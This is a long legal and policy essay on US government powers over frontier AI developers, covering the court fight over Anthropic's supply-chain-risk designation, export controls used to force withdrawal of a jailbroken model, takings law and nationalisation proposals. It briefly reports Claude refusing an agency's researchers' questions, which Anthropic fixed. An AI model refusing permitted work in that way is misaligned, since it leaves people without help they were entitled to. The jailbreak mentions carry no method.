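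On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the words "otherwise manipulate". He held that manipulating something can mean arranging or controlling it skilfully, without any bad motive, and that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. He wrote that the question is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association.

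Judge Henderson dissented, reading the law as a response to people who subvert products by deception. She objected that the majority's definition makes a contractor a supply-chain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

Henderson's reading fits the list of verbs better. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" describe attacks, which suggests that the general phrase after them does too. The majority's best argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in FASCSA where section 3252 has "an adversary". That suggests Congress meant to cover more suppliers, but not necessarily to treat an ordinary design choice as an attack.

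The majority also accepted evidence that Lin had discounted. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. In Lin's account of what appear to be the same incidents, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to the military use in question.

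Judge Rao, the other member of the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same is true of every other frontier model, including those the Pentagon bought instead. Any supplier would fail a test based on opacity, so such a test leaves the choice of whom to exclude almost entirely to the secretary.

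### Where the litigation stands

The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on the Constitution. The Washington court held that motive is irrelevant under FASCSA. It did not dispute that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic lacked one. But it rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim, while Lin upheld one arising from the same dispute.

In practice the government needed only one court victory, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out. The FASCSA exclusion remains in force, so defence contractors may not use Claude in Pentagon work. Lin's injunction still protects Anthropic from the wider ban on commercial dealings.

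On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. They called the designation a pretext because Hegseth had announced it four days before he made the formal findings, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also warned that developers would stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a ban.

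The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). This claim is hard to accept, since the ruling is the first to interpret the statute and applies to any technology supplier. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

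### Which threat worked

The blacklisting did not get the Pentagon what it had asked for, because Anthropic kept its two limits. Michael said in October that the company's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion. A procurement ban is an awkward way to obtain a product because carrying out the threat means the government has to stop using the product. A developer with enough private customers can also survive the ban, at least if courts strike down any wider boycott.

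The ban may have had more influence on other companies. The day after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced its own contract for classified work and said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Endrias and Rozenshtein note a debate over whether the published terms are much stricter than "all lawful use". If the contract did impose those limits, the Pentagon accepted roughly the same restrictions for which it had punished another supplier.

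Export controls proved far more effective. They threatened Anthropic's sales to all its customers, took effect the same evening and cost the government nothing. Anthropic had refused officials' request to withdraw Fable, but withdrew it within hours after they ordered the company to cut off foreigners' access. There is no sign that officials also asked for a copy of the weights or a military contract.

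### The October warning and the task force

In an interview with The Information, a technology publication, Emil Michael agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He said the government had put Anthropic under them within two hours of the company's refusal to pull back the jailbroken model. He added that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

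He was speaking as a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, but the task force could use that time to review which existing powers officials should rely on. Michael's job is to build a system for developers to report breaches, jailbreaks and similar problems (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

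The task force's leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate fixes. A White House task force cannot create legal duties by issuing a warning, so its demands depend on the powers of its members' departments. Michael's remarks indicated to developers which powers those might be. A developer thinking of leaving an incident out of its reports now has to weigh the chance of another letter like the one in June.

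### When pressure becomes coercion

Officials may ask a company for almost anything and criticise it when it refuses. The Supreme Court set the main limit in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had allegedly told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment. An official may try to persuade, but may not use the threat of legal action to punish or suppress views the government dislikes. Courts distinguish persuasion from threats by looking at the official's power over the company, the words used and how the company understood them.

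Hegseth's ban on commerce with Anthropic resembles what Vullo allegedly did, since both officials put pressure on a target through the companies it depended on. When the government argued that a contract dispute involves conduct and not speech, Lin answered that the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument about business relationships in *Vullo*.

The request to OpenAI is harder to classify. Officials had power over the company and had used it on a competitor two weeks earlier, which suggests a threat. But they asked for a delay on security grounds, not for different opinions. Cato Institute scholars argue that building and using AI involves so much expression that the First Amendment protects it. They suggest that Michael's words could amount to jawboning, the use of informal threats to get what officials could not lawfully order. Courts have not decided how far the First Amendment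 protects the release of a model.

Officials could probably lawfully threaten export controls to make a developer fix a serious jailbreak, because the demand would address the same danger as the controls. But *Vullo* would plainly apply if they threatened controls to make the model give friendlier answers about the president.

Suppose instead that officials offered to lift a control in return for a copy of the weights for the Army. *Vullo* would help the developer less, because officials would not be trying to suppress its views. A stronger argument would be that the 2018 act lets officials restrict exports only as far as national security or foreign policy requires, and that supplying the Army is a different purpose. The developer could also cite *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not use a land permit to extract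 property unrelated to the harm the permit is meant to prevent. No court has applied that rule to export licences.

Winning such a case would still take time and evidence. Officials seldom put an improper threat in writing, and a developer that depends on their goodwill has a strong reason not to sue. Michael's interview may help a future plaintiff, because he described the threat in public.

### A lawful power to block a model

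The government should have some power of this kind, so that it can stop a model's release within hours if the model could help strangers break into power companies' networks. The Center for American Progress accepts this and says the June order may even have been legitimate. But it objects that the president acted in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress, after months of fighting with the company. It describes a hypothetical administration that approves the models of a company in which the president's family has invested and holds back a competitor's.

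Cato is more worried about speech. A president could call a model dangerous when he really objected to its politics, and without published reasons the public could not check his claim. Lin's ruling shows that a judge can examine national security claims and reject them, so Cato goes too far when it says a company cannot turn to the courts. But export orders are harder to challenge than procurement bans, and a model can lose most of its commercial value while the case is pending.

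Days before the June letter arrived, Amodei himself wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if outside assessors found that it posed unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The June order fit the first part of his proposal better than the second. An outside company had apparently found the jailbreak, but no public standard defined an unacceptable risk, and no independent party had judged between the two accounts.

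The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, provided the executive discloses the restriction, courts can review it and perhaps Congress can override it. It cites the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act as early attempts to address some of these problems. Such a statute would make it easier to shut down a model lawfully, including for American users, whom export law covers only incidentally. It would also give a developer a published standard to argue about in court, which Anthropic did not have in June.

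## Would the government have to pay, and could Congress nationalise a developer?

Even when a seizure is lawful, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes for public use. The clause binds Congress as well as the president, so Congress could nationalise a developer but would have to pay for it. The amount would depend heavily on what the government took. A court might award nothing for a secret copy of the weights and tens of billions of dollars for a year's control of the business.

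### Trade secrets and promises

The main precedent on secret information is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984). To register its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency safety data that had cost more than $23.6 million to develop. Congress let the agency use one company's data to assess a competitor's product and publish much of the data. The Court held that the data were property to the extent that Missouri law protected them as trade secrets, and that use by others was enough to destroy that property even if the data remained useful to Monsanto.

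Monsanto's right to payment depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when the company submitted its data. Between October 1972 and September 1978 the law guaranteed it for trade secrets, so breaching that guarantee could be a taking. The Court found no taking for data submitted before or after that period. There was no guarantee before 1972, and after 1978 the law openly allowed the agency to use and disclose the data, which Monsanto accepted in return for registration.

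If federal agents copied a developer's weights by force, the developer would have a stronger claim than Monsanto had, because it had not agreed to any such exchange. If a developer handed over a model under a testing agreement, its claim would depend on the terms. Passing the model to the Army could be a taking if the agreement limited its use to safety testers, but not if it allowed any government use.

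A secret copy that only the military uses is a harder case. The government would argue that a trade secret's value is the owner's advantage over competitors, and that the Army does not compete with the developer. The developer would answer that the Court treated use by others as enough for a taking, and that it could have charged the Army for a licence. The developer's answer seems better, because a right to exclude others is worth little if a customer can refuse to pay and use the secret anyway.

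Some scholars think this protection already goes too far. The law professor Kapczynski objects that companies now use the Takings Clause to attack ordinary disclosure laws, such as those on cigarette ingredients and drug prices. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court relied on the clause to block a Massachusetts law requiring tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. A developer could bring a similar challenge if Congress made it publish its training methods.

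### Raisins, pesticides and models

In the 2002–2003 season, federal rules required raisin growers to set aside 47 per cent of their crop for the government, free of charge. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes personal property, just as it must when it takes land. The raisin requirement was a taking even though the growers were entitled to any profit left over from the government's sale of the raisins.

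The Court distinguished taking property from regulating its use. Regulation can make personal property worthless without entitling the owner to payment, so a ban on releasing or exporting a model costs the government much less than a seizure.

A developer whose weights were copied would compare them to the raisins in *Horne*, where the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes personal property. The government would reply that the growers no longer had their raisins, whereas the developer still has its weights. If agents carried off the drives, *Horne* would plainly apply to the drives, but those are worth little. To be paid for the weights stored on them, the developer would also need *Monsanto*, which held that trade secrets can be property protected by the Takings Clause.

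*Horne* would be more useful against a law that demanded a copy of the weights as a condition of releasing a model, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill might. The government argued in *Horne* that the growers chose to enter the raisin market and so accepted its conditions. At the hearing, according to Manatt's *The California Raisins Strike Back*, Justice Alito asked whether the same logic would let the government demand every third phone from a phone maker. The Court ruled that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can withhold until growers give up their constitutional rights.

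The justices distinguished *Monsanto* partly because pesticides, unlike raisins, are dangerous. A frontier model that could help attackers shut down a power company looks more like a pesticide, so Congress could probably make developers submit it for safety tests before release. But *Monsanto* requires such a condition to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Safety might justify giving the weights to testers for a month, but it would not justify letting the Army keep them for its own operations.

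### Testers on the premises

The government may also have to pay for access to property that it does not keep. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a California rule letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was a taking. The Court reasoned that the rule removed the owners' right to keep people off their land. The owners did not have to prove that the visits had cost them anything.

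Compulsory evaluation access resembles this if officials work inside a developer's offices. If they query a model from their own building, nobody enters the developer's land. The developer could still argue that the testers were occupying its computers, but a court that accepted this argument would be extending a decision about physical entry to remote use.

The government's better argument is that the Court made exceptions in *Cedar Point*. OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* lists three: isolated trespasses, long-standing limits on property rights, and access that an owner must allow in return for a government benefit. Justice Breyer warned in dissent that the ruling endangered inspections of food plants. Chief Justice Roberts answered that the government can require such inspections as a condition of permits and licences, as Howe reports in *Court holds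 that regulation guaranteeing union access*.

This exception is hard to apply to AI because a developer does not need a federal licence to release a model, and Trump's June order disclaims any plan to require one. A compulsory test would therefore not be a condition of any permit. Sachs (2022), in *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery*, reads the decision as also letting the government require access to avoid a risk to the public. That reading would cover tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

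If Congress made government access to a model a condition of a licence, the government would have to show an "essential nexus" between the access and the licence's purpose, and "rough proportionality" between the burden and the risk. A month of testing for dangerous abilities would probably meet both requirements. Even if a court called the testing a taking, the government might owe little more than the cost of chips and staff for that month.

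### How a court sets the price

A developer would normally sue for payment in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, where a judge decides without a jury. It would have six years to sue and, if it won, would receive interest from the date of the taking. Because owners can sue for payment afterwards, the Supreme Court in *Monsanto* refused to let a judge block the pesticide law merely on the ground that the government had not yet paid. To stop a seizure, a developer would have to argue that officials lacked authority for it. Congress has also set up a permanent fund to pay judgments against the United States, which weakens Justice Douglas's argument in the steel case that only Congress can provide the money.

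Compensation is usually the property's market value at the time of the taking. Courts measure what the owner lost, not what the government gained, so the Army's urgent need for a model would not raise the award. This rule can reduce an award to nothing. In *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003), a state had used the interest on clients' deposits with their lawyers to pay for legal aid. The Supreme Court held that the state owed nothing because the deposits were too small or held too briefly to have earned the clients any net interest.

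If the government takes property temporarily, it usually owes a fair rent, but it may owe more if it takes over a working business. In 1942 the Army took over the Kimball Laundry's plant in Omaha and kept it for more than three years. The company had no other plant, so it could not serve its customers. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the government also had to pay for any lasting loss of customers, which is part of a company's going-concern value (what a working business is worth beyond its buildings and machines).

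The government may also have to compensate owners for losses their businesses make while it runs them. In 1943 it seized the country's coal mines to avert a strike, and raised the miners' pay. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), one mine owner won $2,241.46 for operating losses. Four justices thought the government should bear all such losses, just as it could have kept the profits. Justice Reed, whose vote decided the case, thought it should pay only for losses caused by its own decisions.

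This disagreement matters for AI because many developers already lose money. Fortune (2026) described companies burning tens of billions of dollars a year, though Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter. Suppose a developer would have lost $10 billion in a year on its own but loses $14 billion under government control. The government would owe $14 billion under the four justices' rule and $4 billion under Reed's.

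### Three seizures from one developer

Suppose a developer is worth $200 billion. It expects its newest model to earn $12 billion in profit before something better replaces it, or $3 billion if competitors have the same weights. These figures and those in the table are invented for illustration.

| What the government does | What the developer could claim | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a secret copy for the military | A licence at $300 million a year for two years, plus $180 million for a 2 per cent risk of a leak that would cost $9 billion | $780 million |
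| Shares a copy with competitors | $12 billion in expected profit, less the $3 billion it can still earn | $9 billion |
| Runs the whole business for a year | $6 billion in rent, $4 billion in operating losses that officials caused, and a $30 billion fall in the value of the business | $40 billion |

If the military keeps a secret copy of a model, the developer loses only a sale, because it can still serve everyone else. The government would destroy most of the model's commercial value by sharing the weights with competitors. Taking over the whole business would affect every product the developer sells, and its customers may not come back.

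The licence fee is hard to prove because developers do not usually sell unrestricted copies of their best weights. The closest comparison may be Anthropic's Pentagon contract, which The UnPopulist's *The Department of Defense Threatens to Appropriate an AI Company* puts at $200 million, but that contract covered only a service with limits on its use. The government would cite *Brown* and argue that the developer had lost nothing. The developer would have a good reply if the military had been willing to pay for a licence before it took the copy.

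The biggest dispute would probably be over how long the developer would have kept its lead. If the lead would have lasted half as long, the claim for sharing the weights might fall from $9 billion to $4.5 billion. For the year-long seizure, the government might show that competitors would have taken $20 billion of the business's value anyway, cutting the total from $40 billion to $20 billion. The claim for the secret copy depends much less on this forecast, since halving the cost of a leak would reduce it by only $90 million.

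### Buying or condemning a company

Congress could appropriate money to buy a developer from willing owners. It could also condemn the company, which means forcing the owners to sell at a price that a court can review. The Constitution requires condemnation to be for a public use, but the Supreme Court in *Monsanto* left it almost entirely to Congress to decide what counts. National security, or a dividend for the public, would very likely qualify.

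Congress has reorganised an industry this way before. In the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974), the Supreme Court let it transfer the lines of bankrupt railways to a new corporation, Conrail, because the owners could sue for any shortfall in the payment. A law that named a single AI developer might also be challenged as a bill of attainder (a law that punishes someone without a trial), but fair payment would make it look much less like a punishment.

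The main obstacle is cost. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in a March funding round, according to Masnick, so half the company would have cost about $426 billion.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a way for the government to take stakes in AI companies without paying for them. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would claim half of every "systemically important" company in the AI industry, from developers to chip makers, and send annual payments to every American, according to *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026). Sanders calls this a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares. He argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the models draw on generations of other people's writing, art and research.

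The law professor Ilya Somin replies in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that calling a seizure a tax does not change what it is. If it did, he says, Congress could take a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land rights. This is persuasive, although the label still matters because the Supreme Court has said that taxes are not takings. A tax normally demands money and leaves owners in control of their property, but Sanders also wants voting rights and board seats. Congress could avoid most of the problem by taxing the companies' profits in cash and using the proceeds to buy shares.

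### Shares in return for help

The government can also ask for shares when a company wants something from it. The Trump administration converted federal grants to Intel into a stake of roughly 10 per cent, according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026). In June the Cato Institute (2026) reported that the administration had acquired stakes in more than 20 companies. By November the government held stakes in 40, according to Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026), which calls them bids for control without an exit strategy.

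An owner who accepts such a deal has trouble claiming compensation later. In 2008 the government took almost 80 per cent of the insurer AIG in return for an $85 billion rescue loan. A trial judge ruled in 2015 that officials had no authority to demand the shares, but awarded the shareholders nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2017, ruling that the claim belonged to the company, not its shareholders.

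A developer that ran out of cash would be in a similar position. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a public bailout of the industry should mean nationalising it. This would be much easier legally than seizing a healthy company, since the developer would consent and its shares might be worth little without the aid. But a developer with other investors could refuse. If officials then threatened it with export controls, it could cite *Koontz*, the case on land permits.

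### Owning shares and controlling a model

Wu asks separately which forms of ownership share out AI's profits and which strengthen public oversight. A form of ownership can share out profits without strengthening oversight at all, because a shareholder does not own the company's weights and has no right to a copy of them.

| Form of ownership | Share of the profits | Say over the model |
|---|---|---|
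| Small stake without votes | Small | None |
| 5 per cent with votes | Small | Little, because other owners can outvote it |
| Half the votes and half the board | Half | Can block decisions but not impose them |
| "Golden share" with special veto rights | Little or none | A veto over certain decisions |
| The whole company | All profits and losses | Full control, through directors it appoints |

OpenAI's proposed 5 per cent stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion. A golden share could bring the government no money and still let officials stop a model's release. Trump secured one in U.S. Steel as part of its sale to Nippon Steel, which gave Washington unusual power over the company's operations. Sanders's bill would give the government both half the stock and equal board representation, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*.

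Company structure further weakens the link between owning shares and having control. Anthropic set up a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of its directors. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders hold shares with extra votes. A government that bought ordinary shares in either company could own a large stake without gaining control. If it gained control but left some shares in private hands, the other shareholders could sue when it made the company give the Army a model for free.

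### For and against nationalisation

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to nationalise AI companies much more for control than for dividends. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), published by Zeteo in October, he describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Outsiders cannot tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to attract investors, and Ackerman thinks the owners are unfit to keep the technology in either case. In an earlier article for Forever Wars, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he argues that only the state has enough power to match the owners' power.

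Sam Altman said in March that it might be better if building artificial general intelligence were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

When readers took Ackerman's column for a bailout plan, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He admitted he had not known how much France paid for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. He also called the Defense Production Act a possible means of carrying out his plan. But the Act's general power to take property lapsed in 1953, so the plan would need a new statute. It would also need a great deal of public money.

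The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, opposes even small public stakes, which he calls "soft" nationalisation. He mainly argues that competition reveals which ideas work, whereas if the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Somin adds that a future president would inherit any control Congress created, and asks Sanders's supporters whether they want Trump to run the industry.

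Thierer's argument about competition is weaker at the frontier, where only a few companies can afford to compete. Ackerman's evidence does not by itself justify public ownership either. If a model might be extremely dangerous, the government needs the power to examine it and stop its release, but it can have that power without owning the developer. Ownership could make officials less careful, because the Treasury would profit when a new model went on sale.

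*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) proposes small non-voting stakes in developers that benefit from public computing power, defence contracts or other state support. A separate fund would hold the stakes, with barriers to stop politicians from using them to influence regulators or the models. The fund would avoid many of the dangers Thierer describes, but it would leave the present owners in charge of the models, which is what Ackerman most wants to end.

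## Could a developer refuse, and would seized weights be usable

Compensation comes long after a seizure, so a developer that wants to keep its weights private has to stop the order within hours or days. Its chances depend on what the government demands. If officials do take a copy, they still need software, chips and skilled people to run the model.

### The first two days

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday the Commerce Department delivers an order under the Defense Production Act. The developer must serve the Army without its usual contract limits from Wednesday morning, and hand over a copy of the weights on Thursday morning. Its lawyers might proceed like this:

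1. Tuesday, 10 a.m. They check who signed the order and which section of the Act it cites. They tell staff not to move or delete any weights, because destroying what the government has demanded could be a crime.
2. Tuesday, 2 p.m. They ask the department to wait until a judge can hear the case. Government lawyers sometimes agree, because it spares them an emergency ruling. Meanwhile, engineers write sworn statements about the harm the order would do.
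3. Tuesday, 10 p.m. They sue the secretary of commerce and ask for a temporary restraining order, which would keep things as they are for a short time.
4. Wednesday, 9 a.m. The developer starts serving the Army, and states in writing that it considers the order unlawful.
5. Wednesday, 3 p.m. A judge hears both sides and decides whether to freeze the service, the handover or both.
6. The next two weeks. A restraining order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. She then decides whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which can last until the end of the case. The losing side can appeal at once.

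Complying under protest, as lawyers expected Anthropic to do in February, makes sense if the order is for the service, but much less if it is for the weights, because the developer would give up what it was suing to keep. It might instead promise to deliver the weights if the judge upholds the order, and offer to leave a sealed copy with the court until then.

That offer would show good faith, but executives who missed the Thursday deadline would still risk prosecution. The Supreme Court held in a tax case, *Cheek v. United States* (1991), that someone who honestly misunderstands the law has not broken it wilfully, but that believing the law unconstitutional is no defence. If courts applied the same rule here, an executive who misread the order would be safer than one who refused to comply on free-speech grounds.

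### Why a copy is hard to undo

To get an injunction, the developer must show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour granting one. The last requirement is difficult to meet against the armed forces. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's sonar training, largely because it accepted senior officers' account of what the training required.

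A judge can suspend a service order with little lasting damage to either side. The developer switches off the Army's access, its contract limits apply again, and the government pays for what it used.

If officials have already copied the weights, the developer can still sue. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the tax authorities obtained tapes of the church's conversations with its lawyers while an appeal was pending. The Supreme Court held that the appeal could continue because a judge could still order the government to return or destroy its copies.

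A judge who ordered the government to delete a model's weights would struggle to check that every copy on a classified network was gone. Engineers might also have used the copied model's answers to train a smaller one, which would remain after the original files were deleted, so an effective order would have to cover such models too. Judges therefore have more reason to freeze a handover for two weeks than to freeze a service, unless the government can show that it needs the weights at once.

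### Evidence the developer cannot see

The government might support its claim of urgency with classified evidence that only the judge may read. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged an order to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site. An appeals court held that the company had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence but not the classified evidence, and a developer could expect much the same treatment.

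The government may not need secret evidence. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices relied only on the public record and gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about national security. Judges defer less when officials contradict themselves, as Judge Lin found they had in the blacklisting case.

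### The orders against Apple

Courts have rarely ordered a technology company to work against its own product. The closest cases are the government's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple open locked iPhones under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that helps courts carry out their existing powers. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court had upheld an order under that law requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled.

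In October 2015, prosecutors asked a magistrate judge in Brooklyn to make Apple bypass the passcode on a drug suspect's iPhone. Apple already knew how to unlock the phone's old operating system and had helped in at least 70 earlier cases, but it objected when the judge asked for its views before ruling.

On 29 February 2016, Orenstein (2016) refused the government's request to make Apple help investigators (*In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*). He reasoned that the All Writs Act fills gaps Congress did not foresee, and cannot give officials a power that Congress has considered and declined to grant. Congress had passed detailed laws on when companies must help investigators, and none of them required Apple to provide the help requested.

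Orenstein would have denied the government's request even if the Act had applied. Apple had no part in the crime, and he was not convinced that the government needed its help, because officials in another case had described a tool for bypassing passcodes. He also thought that a burden could be unreasonable even if it cost little. He had asked the government whether the same power could force a drug maker that opposed the death penalty to supply drugs for executions. The government answered only that this would depend on the facts.

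The San Bernardino case went further, because the government wanted software that did not yet exist. Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in the Californian city in December 2015, and the FBI could not unlock his iPhone. On 16 February 2016, a court ordered Apple to write software that would let agents try passcodes rapidly without the phone erasing its data. Apple's lawyers called the order "unprecedented and oppressive", according to The Intercept's *Eight Memorable Passages From Apple's Fiery Response to the FBI* (2016).

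The US government (2016) argued in its brief that the work was modest, because Apple itself estimated that it would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and the government would pay. It added that in 1980 an appeals court had made a telephone company program its computers to trace calls. Apple (2016) replied that telephone companies were already using such tracing tools, whereas the FBI wanted a new operating system that Apple considered too dangerous to create. Apple also objected to the "conscription" of its engineers to write code against their values.

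In its brief, the government also threatened that, if Apple preferred, the FBI could ask for Apple's source code and the electronic signature that makes an iPhone accept new software, and do the work itself. The government cited a 2014 appeals court ruling that upheld contempt penalties against Lavabit, a small email company, for failing to hand over its encryption keys as ordered. The court upheld the penalties mainly because Lavabit had not properly raised its objections in the trial court. An AI developer that refused to retrain a model could face a similar demand for the weights and training code, and its lawyers would have to raise every objection in their first filing.

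Neither Apple case produced a binding precedent. Prosecutors told the California court on 28 March that they had got into Farook's phone without Apple, according to the US Department of Justice's *Government's Status Report* (2016). DW's *US unlocks San Bernardino killer's iPhone* (2016) reports that a third party had helped them. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) ended the dispute without a ruling on the merits. In Brooklyn the government appealed, but someone supplied the passcode in April and a judge dismissed the request as moot, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*.

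### What an express statute changes

As Rozenshtein argues, the government would have a stronger case under an express statute such as the Defense Production Act. Orenstein's main objection, that Congress had withheld the power, would not apply if the Act covered the demand. The developer also could not rely on the tests from the telephone case, such as how closely the company is connected to the matter, because those tests limit orders under the All Writs Act.

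This advantage extends only to what the statute covers, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers retraining. If the government demanded a copy of the weights, another part of Orenstein's reasoning would help the developer. He thought it absurd that a court could order help that Congress had once required and later chosen not to require. That supports the argument that Title I cannot revive the requisition power that lapsed in 1953, although letting a power expire is less deliberate than repealing it.

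### Is training a model speech?

Even an express statute must comply with the First Amendment. A developer that received an order to train the refusals out of its model could make this argument:

1. When a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, it expresses its own values.
2. An order to remove those refusals makes the developer express values it rejects.
3. The government's need for the altered model does not justify doing so.

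The best support for the first premise is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered, but a majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. A developer that trains its model to follow written principles does something similar. Anthropic, for example, publishes a "constitution" that describes how it wants Claude to behave.

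Parts of *Moody* also help the government. The majority did not decide whether an algorithm is expressive if it responds only to what users do. Justice Barrett wondered whether a company expresses anything when it lets an AI system choose which posts to remove. Training a model falls somewhere in between, because people write the principles but cannot fully predict the model's answers. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The first premise is plausible for refusals that follow a published policy, but weaker for the rest of a model's behaviour.

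The second premise is harder to defend. A government lawyer would argue that a model supplied to the military is a product, like a truck, and that a soldier who asked it to plan a drone's route would not think its developer endorsed the mission. In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to require law schools to admit military recruiters as a condition of federal funding, partly because nobody would take the recruiters' presence as the schools' own message. The government cited that case against Apple and added that nobody outside the company would see the code.

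Apple answered that speech needs no audience, and that writing software is very different from letting a recruiter use a room. A developer could also cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. But both sides had agreed that the websites were expressive, and the Pentagon would not concede that a targeting system is.

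The compelled-speech argument would depend largely on which refusals the order removed. An order to make a model sound less "woke", the kind of abuse the Cato Institute fears, would compel speech on almost any view, but an order to make it calculate flight paths looks more like a demand for a function than for speech. The argument is also weak against demands to remove a contract clause or hand over existing weights, because neither requires the developer to say anything new.

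If a judge accepted both premises, the government would normally have to show that it had a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it. National defence is a compelling interest, but in February other developers were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms, so the Pentagon could have bought from them instead. If the judge saw only an incidental effect on speech, the government would only have to show that, without the order, it would serve a substantial interest less effectively. It would probably meet that test during a war. The outcome would therefore depend mainly on whether the judge accepted the second premise.

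### What officials would hold

If the developer lost in court, officials would have a set of very large files. They could get some of the other things they needed without the developer's help:

| What the model needs | Where officials could get it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Software to run it | The developer, under the same order, or open-source programs | A closed model may have an unusual design |
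| Chips and power | Government data centres or cloud companies | Software written for one kind of chip may not run on another |
| Engineers to operate it | Cloud companies or defence contractors | They need security clearances and time to learn the system |
| Filters and monitoring | Contractors could build new ones | New filters may miss attacks that the developer already blocks |
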